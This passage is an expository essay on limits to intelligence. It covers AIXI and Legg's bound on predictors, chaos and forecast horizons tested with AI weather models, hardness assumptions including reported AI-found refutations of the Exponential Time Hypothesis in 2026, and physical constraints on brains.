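Although AIXI is uncomputable, a computable program could in principle come as close to its score as anyone liked. Nearly all of the score comes from a finite number of environments and a finite number of steps in each, so a finite table could list what AIXI does in every situation that might arise within those steps. The program would only have to look up its next action in the table. Nobody could store such a table or work out its entries, so in practice the obstacle is a shortage of computation and memory.

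The measure also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because the length of the shortest program varies with the language, and the weights change with it. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a badly chosen language can make AIXI expect permanent punishment for leaving some fixed routine, so that it never tries anything else. No one can calculate the score of a person or a present AI system either, because there is no general way to compute *K*. The formula therefore defines a maximum without showing how far below it people or machines are.

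### Why powerful predictors must be complex

In 2006 Legg asked whether a short and elegant program could be a powerful predictor. He counted a program as having learned a sequence of 0s and 1s if, from some point on, it predicted every digit correctly. No program can learn every sequence that a computer can generate. Given any predictor, a programmer can write a second program that runs a copy of it and always outputs the opposite of the digit the copy predicts, so the predictor is wrong every time.

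The second program needs to be only slightly longer than the predictor inside it. A predictor that can learn every sequence generated by programs of up to *n* bits must therefore be roughly *n* bits long. Legg also showed that predictors this powerful exist and needn't be much longer than that. But beyond a certain complexity, a given set of axioms can't prove that any particular predictor is this powerful, another consequence of incompleteness.

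Legg's result rules out a short master algorithm that can learn anything, but it doesn't cap how powerful a predictor can be, since a longer program can always learn more. A language model with a trillion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each has room for 16 trillion bits of complexity, and its designers didn't have to write most of it because training sets the numbers. People are limited in the same way, since somebody with a perfect simulation of a person's brain could produce a sequence that the person would always guess wrong.

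### Predicting a chaotic system

Better predictions are something people definitely want, and here one of the proved limits makes a practical difference. In a *chaotic* system, such as the weather, small differences grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error δ, then after a time *t* the error is about δe^(λ*t*), where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ. Setting δe^(λ*T*) equal to Δ and solving for *T* gives the longest useful forecast:

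*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, so that λ is ln 2 divided by two, or about 0.35 per day. If the starting error is 1% of the size that makes a forecast useless, the forecast stays useful for 13.3 days. Measurements ten times as accurate would extend this to 19.9 days, and each further tenfold improvement would add another 6.6 days.

The gain depends heavily on the doubling time. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) gives a doubling time of about one day in present forecasts, which would reduce the gain from a tenfold improvement to 3.3 days. A more intelligent forecaster could build a better model or place the weather stations more cleverly, but its measurements would still have limited accuracy.

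Ganguly derives nearly the same formula and argues that no reasoner can work out, for every chaotic system, how far ahead its own predictions are reliable. He suggests that the errors language models accumulate in long chains of reasoning may be an example of such a limit, but calls this illustrative rather than empirical. His proof is only a sketch, and even if it holds, it rules out only a method that would work for every system. Weather forecasters, for example, have a good idea of how far ahead to trust their forecasts because they can compare old ones with what happened.

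### Lorenz's two-week limit

By the formula alone, improving measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely, though with diminishing returns. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the weather has a stricter limit, now often called the butterfly effect.

The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, from gusts of wind to weather systems thousands of kilometres across, and errors double faster in the smaller ones. An error about a gust soon spoils the forecast for a cloud, then for a storm and eventually for a whole continent. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that errors take seven days to spread to the largest systems from those half their size, and that each further halving of size halves the time. The total is 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + ..., which never exceeds 14 days however many steps there are. Accurate measurements of ever smaller motions would add ever shorter steps, so they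 could never extend the forecast beyond 14 days.

Physics-based simulations support this picture. Selz and Craig ran five simulations on a 2.5-kilometre grid, with starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of today's usual uncertainty. Within 12 hours, the variance between their winds had grown about 100,000-fold, mostly around storms and heavy rain. After two days, growth had slowed to the usual rate of doubling about once a day. Selz and Craig say the butterfly effect would start to dominate only if starting errors fell to about a tenth of their present size. The limits of today's forecasts are therefore not an observation of Lorenz's limit, which rests on theory and simulation.

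The two-week figure is less certain than the argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory guaranteeing the decay of predictability "says nothing about the rate of decay". *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* reports that the main objection to his 1969 model is that its equations describe flow in only two dimensions. In newer simulations, errors level off after about 17 days at middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

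### A test with a machine-learning model

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit against real weather with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on past weather records. They chose 732 starting times in 2020, made a forecast from each and compared it with the actual weather. They then calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error, made a small adjustment and repeated the process many times, gradually extending the forecast to 14 days. For 61 of the starting times, they extended it to 32 days.

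The adjustments cut the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In the longer runs, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33. Vonich and Hakim argue that if small errors wiped out all predictability within two weeks, no starting conditions should have given such good results. They suspect that errors in small motions affect the large-scale weather only weakly. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had already suggested that large-scale errors, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest scales, may often limit forecasts.

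But these were hindcasts. The adjustments to the starting conditions were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, so they were plausible, but nobody could have found them at the time without knowing the next month's weather. Longer forecasts also needed ever finer adjustments. Vonich and Hakim stopped at 14 days with 32-bit numbers because of the loss of precision, and used 64-bit numbers to go further. This fits the horizon formula, in which each extra day requires a more precise starting point.

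A more basic objection is that models like GraphCast don't reproduce the growth of small errors. Selz and Craig (2023) found this in Pangu-Weather, another machine-learning model. When they made the starting differences a thousand times smaller, the differences grew no faster than before, and after three days the variance between forecasts was five orders of magnitude lower than in a physics-based model. If the atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, the weather would be predictable without limit. None of the six AI models in their 2026 study, which included GraphCast, reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. GraphCast did show fast growth, but it came from numerical noise and shrank about fivefold on a different kind of processor.

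In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year and found that the stable ones removed noise added to their inputs. A model that removes small disturbances can't show that such disturbances are harmless in the real atmosphere.

Vonich and Hakim can reply that they compared their forecasts with real weather, not with another GraphCast run. But adjusting the starting conditions could still have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When they gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by at most 21%. That was on the fourth day, when GraphCast's error fell by 62%. Some of this gap is unrelated to GraphCast's faults, because Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data.

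In their next study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The gap between the two models' average improvements narrowed from 64% to 10%, which suggests that some of the original adjustments had corrected errors in GraphCast rather than in the weather data. Two weeks now looks doubtful as an exact limit, but the experiments don't show that anyone could forecast a particular day's weather a month ahead.

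### What unpredictability leaves open

AI weather forecasts may be so good partly because the models lack the butterfly effect. Pangu-Weather includes separate networks that forecast in steps of 24 hours and of one hour. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that the 24-hour network gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour network for only 2.0, although small errors grew more realistically in the one-hour network. They argue that a model trained on data without fast, small motions can learn the average effect of those motions without their rapid error growth.

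Hassanzadeh and colleagues also recall an old estimate that forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Current AI models learn from around 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely matched the present one. Neural networks don't work that way, so the estimate limited only one method, though it had seemed to limit them all.

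Some things also remain predictable long after the details no longer are. Nobody can forecast the temperature in London at noon on a particular day next July, but it will almost certainly be warmer than in January. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather and ignore the fine detail. Its forecasts five to six weeks ahead were better on several measures than the leading European physics-based forecast.

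Chaos can even make a system easier to control, because small actions have large effects. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers wanted to send the ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet, but it had little fuel left. Its path near the Earth and Moon was so sensitive that a series of small, well-timed burns was enough, and in 1985 it became the first spacecraft to reach a comet. The engineers could measure its position and correct its course along the way, so they didn't have to predict its whole path perfectly in advance.

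## Problems believed to be too slow to solve

For many problems, the obvious method always works but takes far too long. A program could find the shortest round trip through 30 towns by measuring every possible trip, but there are about 4 × 10³⁰ of them. At a billion trips a second, this would take about 10,000 times the age of the universe. A method from 1962 builds long routes out of the best short ones and needs only about a trillion steps, which an ordinary computer can do within hours.

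A problem that is slow to solve limits intelligent machines only if no faster method exists. Mathematicians have proved this for a few problems, but for most they assume it because nobody has found a faster method. In October 2026, AI models apparently disproved one of the most widely used of these assumptions.

### Proved lower bounds

The *running time* of an algorithm is the number of steps it takes, usually in the worst case, as a function of the size *n* of its input. A *lower bound* is a proof that every algorithm for a problem needs at least a certain number of steps.

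Sorting by comparison has a well-known lower bound. Suppose a program sorts *n* names by comparing two at a time. The names could start in any of *n*! orders, where *n*! is *n* × (*n* − 1) × ... × 1. Each comparison has two possible results, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. The program therefore needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons in the worst case, which is roughly *n* log₂ *n*. For 1,000 names, that minimum is 8,530. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than 8,977, so even a superintelligent machine could reduce the worst case by only about 5%.

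But the proof covers only methods that compare items with each other. A teacher can sort 1,000 exam papers marked out of 100 by making 101 piles, one for each possible mark, and putting each paper on the right pile without comparing any two papers. Even a proved lower bound applies only to a particular kind of method, so it is worth checking which methods it covers.

### P, NP and hardness assumptions

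An algorithm is *polynomial* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*² or *n*³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial algorithm can solve. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial algorithm can check. For example, deciding whether a given set of towns has a round trip of under 1,000 kilometres is in NP, because any such trip is itself the proof, and adding up its distances is easy.

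Every problem in P is also in NP. Whether they are the same class is the most famous open question in computer science, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* notes that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists it as unsolved. The round-trip question, known as the travelling-salesman problem, is *NP-complete*, meaning that a polynomial algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Thousands of other problems are also NP-complete.

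Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. This is a *hardness assumption*. The main evidence for it is that people have looked for a polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete problems since the early 1970s and haven't found one.

### The shortest tour of Sweden

Even if P and NP differ, that would only mean that every algorithm for an NP-complete problem is slow on some inputs, and those inputs may never come up in practice.

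On 18 March 2003 the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. The number of possible trips has about 99,000 digits. According to Eurasia Review, his was 855,597 units long, and by June other researchers had proved that no trip could be shorter than 855,528. Any shorter trip would therefore save less than 0.01 per cent.

They could prove this without examining the trips one by one. Their software first solved an easier problem, in which a "trip" may use half of one road and half of another. The best answer to the easier problem is never longer than the shortest real trip, so its length is a lower bound. The software then added rules that excluded more and more of the fractional answers, which raised the bound. On 20 May 2004 the bound reached 855,597, the length of Helsgaun's route, which proved that no trip was shorter. The computation took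 the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

A delivery company would have been happy with the route in March 2003. Chip designers likewise use programs that solve NP-complete logic problems with millions of variables. These programs can solve problems this large because formulas from real chips have a lot of structure.

Good approximations may not always be available, though. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the best known approximations is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as solving an NP-complete problem. OpenAI released a claimed proof in October 2026. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, reports that Moshkovitz, Khot and several other specialists have studied it closely. Moshkovitz titled her talk on it "The Unique Games Conjecture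 – Proved (!!?)". The conjecture also concerns the worst case, so we can conclude little from it about road maps or chips.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

*3-SAT* is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether *n* on/off switches can be set to satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition, or *clause*, mentions at most three switches, as in "switch 1 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 8 is on".

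Trying every setting of n switches takes 2ⁿ steps, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches. Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer published a better algorithm in 1985, whose running time grows as 1.618ⁿ. For 100 switches, that is about 8 × 10²⁰ steps. Later algorithms brought the base down to about 1.31, but the time still grew exponentially.

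In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this kind of progress has a limit. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with *n* variables in O(2^(ε*n*)) steps, where O means "up to a constant multiple". In other words, no algorithm can lower the base of the exponential below some number greater than 1, perhaps 1.2 or 1.001. ETH is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which would still allow an algorithm that takes 2^√*n* steps.

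ETH is useful because it is stronger than P ≠ NP and can rule out algorithms that P ≠ NP alone cannot. For example, consider finding a route that visits every town exactly once on a map where no two roads cross. Researchers can translate a 3-SAT formula of size *s* into such a map with about *s*² towns. If somebody could solve maps of *n* towns in much less than 2^√*n* steps, they could solve the formula in much less than 2ˢ, which would contradict ETH. Algorithms that take roughly 2^√*n* steps already exist, so anyone who believes ETH can stop looking for a substantially better one.

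Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on ETH, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. NDTV reports that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told WIRED that a refutation would affect about 50 of his own papers.

### The refutations of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published a proof that ETH is false, and Anthropic followed within hours. In both cases an internal AI model had found the proof, and both companies give the same date of discovery, 16 October. The algorithms even count the solutions of a formula, which is usually harder than deciding whether one exists. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as

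2^(O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*))

Dividing the exponent by *n* leaves log log *n*/√log *n*, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. It eventually falls below any ε, so ETH fails. But it shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it reaches ½ when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number, and 1/16 when *n* is 2^65,536.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes Anthropic's method, which turns the formula into a network of *K* nodes, each linked to every other. Each link carries a string of bits, and each node has a table of numbers. The number of solutions is a sum over all possible strings, and calculating it directly would be as slow as exhaustive search. The algorithm instead rewrites the sum as many smaller ones, some added and some subtracted, each of which is quick to calculate if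 the computer handles the nodes in the right order. It then merges groups of nodes and does the same to the smaller network.

Each extra level of this process squares the number of nodes, *K*, and so doubles log *K*. It also divides the exponent per bit by a constant, which is √2 in the version Majdoddin analyses. After *j* levels, log *K* has grown by a factor of 2ʲ and the exponent has fallen by a factor of 2^(*j*/2). The saving is therefore proportional to √log *K*, which is why the running time contains the square root of a logarithm.

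Both companies also checked their proofs in Lean. According to the Czech site Root.cz, the Lean version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly weaker bound on the running time than the paper does, but it still refutes ETH. A successful check shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions in the file, but people still have to confirm that the file defines a formula, a computer and a running time correctly.

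Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent examination with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that they asked OpenAI for all its raw data, which it agreed to publish, and warned that nobody should take their participation as certification. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's own mathematical advisory panel had recommended that companies not pick people for early access to results, partly because a company can borrow the reputations of the people it picks. UC San Diego described the examination on 19 November, according to Eurasia Review, which mentions no verdict.

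Shiva Kintali posted a simplified version of OpenAI's proof on the day of the announcement. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they call "elementary and self-contained" (Cook, *An elementary refutation of ETH*, 28 November 2026). They used ChatGPT extensively but describe the main ideas as their own.

Specialists still differ in how they describe the refutation. Brunner and colleagues, a group at MIT, state that ETH is false, whereas *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) refers to preprints that "claim to refute" it. Given two machine-checked proofs and a short one that people can read, it would be very surprising if ETH turned out to be true. Formally, though, the refutation is still a set of preprints under review.

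### What the refutation changes

ETH, a presumed limit on every possible algorithm, is apparently false, but this damages the research built on it less than one might expect. Brunner and colleagues propose replacing it with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. For 3-SAT, this hypothesis amounts to the claim that no algorithm can reduce the exponent from *n* to a smaller power of *n*, such as *n*^0.99. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because they divide the exponent by less than √log *n*, which grows more slowly than any power of *n*.

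Most of the old results still hold, with slightly weaker bounds. For the map without crossing roads, ETH ruled out algorithms substantially faster than 2^√*n*. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out exponents such as *n*^0.49. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) is an attempt to derive some of the bounds from a different assumption.

Some problems can be solved faster in theory, such as choosing the fewest junctions from which cameras could watch every road. *Monotone Local Search* lists several others that apparently can't, mostly because the chosen points must form one connected piece. Writing that condition as a 3-SAT formula takes about *n* log *n* variables, and the extra log *n* factor outweighs the saving.

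The new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open. The new algorithms won't make software faster either. Majdoddin calculated how large a formula must be before Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier ones. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the published bound is better only beyond about 2^33,858 clauses. His improvements lower this to about 2^420, or around 10^126, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. He also argues that no algorithm of the same general design could beat the earlier ones on unrestricted 3-SAT with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables, and estimates that OpenAI's algorithm needs even larger inputs. His paper is an unreviewed preprint that he wrote with Claude, but another researcher separately calculated the same 2^33,858.

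These algorithms are useless for any formula that could physically exist. ETH is false, or very probably false, but it described how running time grows as inputs increase without end, so the resource limit on solving a hard formula with a thousand variables has not changed.

GeekWeek suggests that the result could one day threaten encryption. A code-breaker can write the search for a secret key as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula would have far fewer than 2⁴²⁰ clauses. The security of RSA, a common encryption method, has never depended on ETH. Breaking RSA means finding the prime factors of a large number, and subexponential algorithms for that have existed for decades, so users chose longer keys. A better attack on one cipher would be far more dangerous, and Aaronson has heard from his sources that the AI companies have begun checking whether their models can find such attacks.

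### Limits claimed in November 2026

A month after the refutations, the same two companies claimed to have proved that some new limits exist.

One problem concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers, called a *matrix*. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. Larger grids give longer sums of the same kind. A grid with 13 rows gives more than six billion terms, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Gaussian elimination, a shortcut taught in schools, computes the determinant of that grid in fewer than 2,000 operations. It works because adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged, which is not true of the permanent.

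In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, meaning that any circuit of additions and multiplications that computes it must grow faster than every polynomial. His conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs on 23 November.

The new proofs would not settle P versus NP, even if they are correct. They concern the difficulty of computing an enormous expression, which Eurasia Review explains with the map of Sweden. Each road has a symbol, and the expression multiplies the symbols along each round trip and adds up the results for all the trips. A program that only has to find one short trip doesn't need to compute this expression. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow made the same distinction on 24 November.

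Both proofs come with Lean files, and Anthropic's has passed checks by three independently written verification programs, according to Root.cz. Anthropic warns in its documentation that "No human mathematician has checked the proof," NDTV notes. VP ≠ VNP therefore remains a claim, though it has strong support from automated checks.

Multiplying matrices makes up most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. The ordinary method takes about *n*³ operations to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered it to 2.371. It can't go below 2, because the answer alone contains *n*² numbers, but many researchers thought it could get arbitrarily close to 2.

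OpenAI now claims that the exact value is 2.25. *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives the lower bound as *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions and subtractions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, that is 500 million. The proof has the same form as those based on ETH, but it starts from a theorem rather than an assumption. If matrices could be multiplied any faster, a computer could check lists for repeated entries with less work than mathematicians have proved necessary.

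The Lean file covers only circuits without division, while the paper's claim is broader. iXBT found no announcement of an independent review. OpenAI calls the collection "raw research data, rather than polished academic papers", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years*.

OpenAI makes a similar pair of claims about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. The standard algorithm dates from 1965 and takes about *n* log *n* steps. Root.cz reports a new one that takes about *n*√log *n*, along with a proof that no *linear circuit* can do better. For a million samples, the new algorithm would take about a quarter or a fifth as many steps if the constant factors left out of these formulas were equal, which nobody has shown. Linear circuits can only add numbers and multiply them by fixed constants,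 so a method that did anything else, such as multiplying two samples together, could in principle be faster. Root.cz mentions Lean checks of the main claims but no review by outside mathematicians.

Several of the November results use a common framework based on the geometry of tensors (grids of numbers with more than two dimensions), so a mistake in interpreting that framework could affect more than one of them. If the results hold up, they are hard limits in the same sense as the one on sorting, because no machine can beat them with the permitted operations, however intelligent it is. Root.cz describes a post in which Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, Varun Kanade of Oxford also thinks the results could bring a proof closer, but expects it to need new approaches.

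### How strong a sign 27 years was

Between 1999 and 2026 nobody published a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, and many computer scientists took this as a sign that none existed. They had some reason to, because ETH implied lower bounds for the map problem and hundreds of others, and an algorithm that beat any of these bounds would have refuted ETH. People working on those problems were therefore testing the hypothesis even if they had never thought about 3-SAT, and none of them found such an algorithm.

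But researchers spent much of that time using ETH, and a researcher who accepts a lower bound has little reason to try to beat it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. In the magazine's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard suggests that belief in another conjecture, which an AI model later disproved, had probably held people back. Neither was talking about ETH, but the same could easily have happened with it. A few people did doubt ETH, including Williams, who had been a sceptic for years, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*.

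The record of earlier algorithms also supported ETH less than the phrase "27 years without a faster algorithm" suggests. The base had fallen from 2 to 1.618 and then to about 1.31. If ETH was true, the base had to stop falling somewhere above 1, but nothing in that sequence showed where. Only a proof, not an experiment, could have revealed the new algorithms, because they are slower than the old ones on every input that fits in a computer.

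Then two companies' models found proofs on the same day, and within six weeks there was a version short enough to read in an afternoon. This suggests that people in 1999 lacked an idea, and that the problem stayed open so long because the idea was hard to find. It doesn't mean they were careless, since a short proof is much easier to find once you know the statement is true.

Researchers disproved other hardness assumptions in the same month. One, conjectured for decades, was that determining whether any three of *n* numbers add up to zero takes essentially *n*² steps. Aaronson reports that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, using an idea from an Anthropic model, reduced this to *n*^1.9992. On a list of a billion numbers, that would save less than 2%, even if the new method added no overhead. They also reduced the time to find the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* points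 in a network from about *n*³ to *n*^2.9995.

All three assumptions were wrong by a tiny margin. Decades of failed attempts had been fairly good evidence that there was no easy and dramatic improvement to find, but very poor evidence that the limit was exactly where people had put it. If OpenAI's claim about matrices is right, people also made the opposite mistake, expecting the exponent to fall to 2 when a limit prevents it.

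P ≠ NP rests on the same kind of evidence as ETH did, but more of it. The search has lasted about twice as long, and a refutation would be much more surprising. OpenAI's October release contained no answer either way, "surely not for lack of trying", as Aaronson puts it. Brunner and colleagues nevertheless end their paper with a list of ever weaker hypotheses to fall back on if the Satisfiability Hypothesis also fails, and the last case they consider is that P equals NP.

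## What brains show about limits on intelligence

Brains are the only intelligent systems that scientists have argued, from measurements, are close to a physical limit. The science writer Douglas Fox collected their arguments in *The Limits of Intelligence* (Scientific American, 2011), which the magazine later updated as *The Physical Limits to Genius*. A brain could become more powerful with more neurons (nerve cells), or with neurons that sit closer together and exchange signals faster, but each of these changes has drawbacks that grow quickly.

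### Why bigger brains are slower

Brain size alone does little to increase intelligence. A honeybee's brain weighs about a milligram, yet the bee can navigate mazes and landscapes about as well as a mammal. An elephant's brain is five million times larger than the bee's, and signals take over 100 times longer to cross it. About 97% of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which coordinates its movements. A cow is no smarter than a mouse, although its brain is over 100 times the size.

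Much of the trouble comes from wiring. Neurons send signals along thin fibres called *axons*. In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, so they sit further apart and need longer axons, which delay the signals. A thicker axon carries signals faster, but doubling its width doubles its energy use and raises signal speed by only about 40%. If that relation holds over a wider range, doubling the speed takes about four times the energy, and increasing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as much.

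The human brain has little energy to spare. It makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the calories burned at rest. In the cortex, the brain's outer layer, communication takes about 80% of the energy. Thicker axons also need room. Fox gives the example of the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain. If the bundle grew enough to keep larger halves equally well connected, without extra delay, it would push them so far apart that the benefit would disappear.

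Primates partly avoid this problem. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that most of their cortical neurons stay small in species with larger brains. An owl monkey has about twice the brain mass of a marmoset and about twice as many neurons, whereas a rodent brain with twice the mass of another has only 60% more neurons. People have 86 billion neurons in 1.4 kilograms of brain, and a rodent with that many would need a brain of 45 kilograms. Part of what limits large rodents is therefore specific to how rodent brains scale.

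### How thin an axon can be

Packing neurons more tightly would require thinner axons. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues found something closer to a hard limit on how thin they can be. An axon carries a signal by opening *ion channels*, protein valves that let charged atoms through its membrane. The channels are so small that random thermal motion can open them. A stiffer channel would open by accident less often, but opening it to carry a signal would take more energy. A thick axon has enough channels for the accidental openings to average out, but in a very thin one a single accidental opening can set off a false signal.

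Laughlin told Fox that axons become "impossibly noisy" at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably already fire by accident about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would do so more than 100 times a second. These rates are calculated, but in a 2005 paper Laughlin, Aldo Faisal and John White also compared the theory with anatomy. They put the cut-off at an inner width of about 100 nanometres, lower than the figure Laughlin gave Fox. The necessary molecules could in theory fit into an axon 60 nanometres wide, but in the published measurements they surveyed, the thinnest axons known to carry impulses were 80 to 100 nanometres wide.

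Axons are a good example of something that has reached a limit. Animals have had neurons for hundreds of millions of years, and thinner axons would have saved space, yet apparently no species has them. But this limit applies only to the width of fibres that work by opening ion channels.

### From axons to intelligence

Laughlin himself doubts that brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and expects diminishing returns instead.

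Some evidence suggests that wiring affects intelligence. Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke, neurobiologists at the University of Bremen, concluded that the best predictors of intelligence across species are the number of neurons in the cortex and the speed of their activity. Emiliano Santarnecchi of Harvard Medical School found that people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. These correlations make it plausible that thinner and faster axons would produce a smarter animal, but they don't show how much smarter.

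Food supply may have been an earlier limit that human ancestors escaped. Gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees have 20 to 40 billion neurons and spend up to eight hours a day foraging. Herculano-Houzel argues that they can't get enough calories to support more neurons, and that our ancestors overcame this limit when they began cooking around 1.5 million years ago, which let them get more calories from their food. Their brains then grew from perhaps 40 billion neurons to 60 billion and finally 86 billion. The date for cooking is uncertain, since clear traces of regular fire use are much younger. If she is right, the other apes are at a resource limit, and cooking, a technology outside the brain, raised it for humans.

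Human intelligence, measured by performance across tasks, has also risen greatly without any improvement in neurons. Human brains have changed little in the last 10,000 years, but people can now do calculus and design aircraft because they have writing, numbers and schools.

Roth gives a reason to think evolution has nevertheless found the best design. The brains of honeybees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, but their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events have the same basic arrangement. This could mean there is little room for improvement. But all these animals inherited similar neurons, so the arrangement might be the best only for brains made of such neurons. Heinrich Reichert, a neurobiologist at the University of Basel, compares evolution's task to building a battleship out of modified aeroplane parts. Engineers can instead start from scratch with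 different parts.

### Which constraints machines share

Several of the brain's constraints don't apply to computers, and others apply in a weaker form.

| Constraint on brains | Does it carry over to machines? |
|---|---|
| Birth: a baby's head must fit through the birth canal | No |
| Skull size: the brain must fit inside a head that the body can carry | No. A computer can fill a building, though signals then take longer to cross it |
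| Metabolic supply: a brain runs on about 20 watts, which must come from food | Partly. Machines need energy too, but a large data centre can draw as much power as millions of brains |
| Chemical signalling: even fast axons carry signals at only about 100 metres a second | No. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light |
| Noise: very small components switch by accident | Yes, though the smallest usable size depends on the component |
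| Wiring: connections take up more space and energy as the system grows | Yes |

Nerve impulses are far slower than light. A fast one travels about four metres in the 42 milliseconds that light would need to cross an Earth-sized computer.

Noise is a more serious problem for machines. Manufacturers add boron to silicon to adjust its properties, and Fox warned in 2011 that once transistors shrank to about 10 nanometres, a single boron atom could make them unpredictable. Chipmakers have since reduced this problem by changing the transistor's shape so that the part that switches needs little or no added boron. Some noise remains, but chipmakers were able to redesign the transistor, an option that evolution lacked.

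The brain also seems to be far from the thermodynamic limit on computation. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a LessWrong post, estimates that it uses half a million times more energy than the minimum for its temperature, because every stretch of axon has to pump thousands of ions back after each signal. The figure depends on what counts as one operation in a brain, which nobody has settled. Genewein and colleagues note that analogue computation, which works with continuous quantities, could in principle be more energy-efficient than digital computation.

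### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, argues that no machine could understand anything that people inherently cannot. He gave Patel three reasons in *David Deutsch*. First, a brain can run any program, limited only by speed and memory. Second, people can extend both with the same technology that a rival machine would use. Third, no idea needs a special kind of hardware. If mathematical insight depended on one part of the brain, a computer could replace that part by calculating and sending the same signals.

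The first premise is the best supported, since anyone with enough paper and patience can carry out the steps of a program by hand. But following the steps isn't the same as understanding the program. A commenter in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, another LessWrong post, argues that even a child in kindergarten could learn the symbol manipulations behind all of computing without knowing what they were for. Another objection in the same discussion is that people can't check whether some ideas are beyond them, because they would have to think of those ideas first. The second premise is mostly a prediction. A calculator speeds up arithmetic, but no device yet makes a person's thinking as a whole ten times faster.

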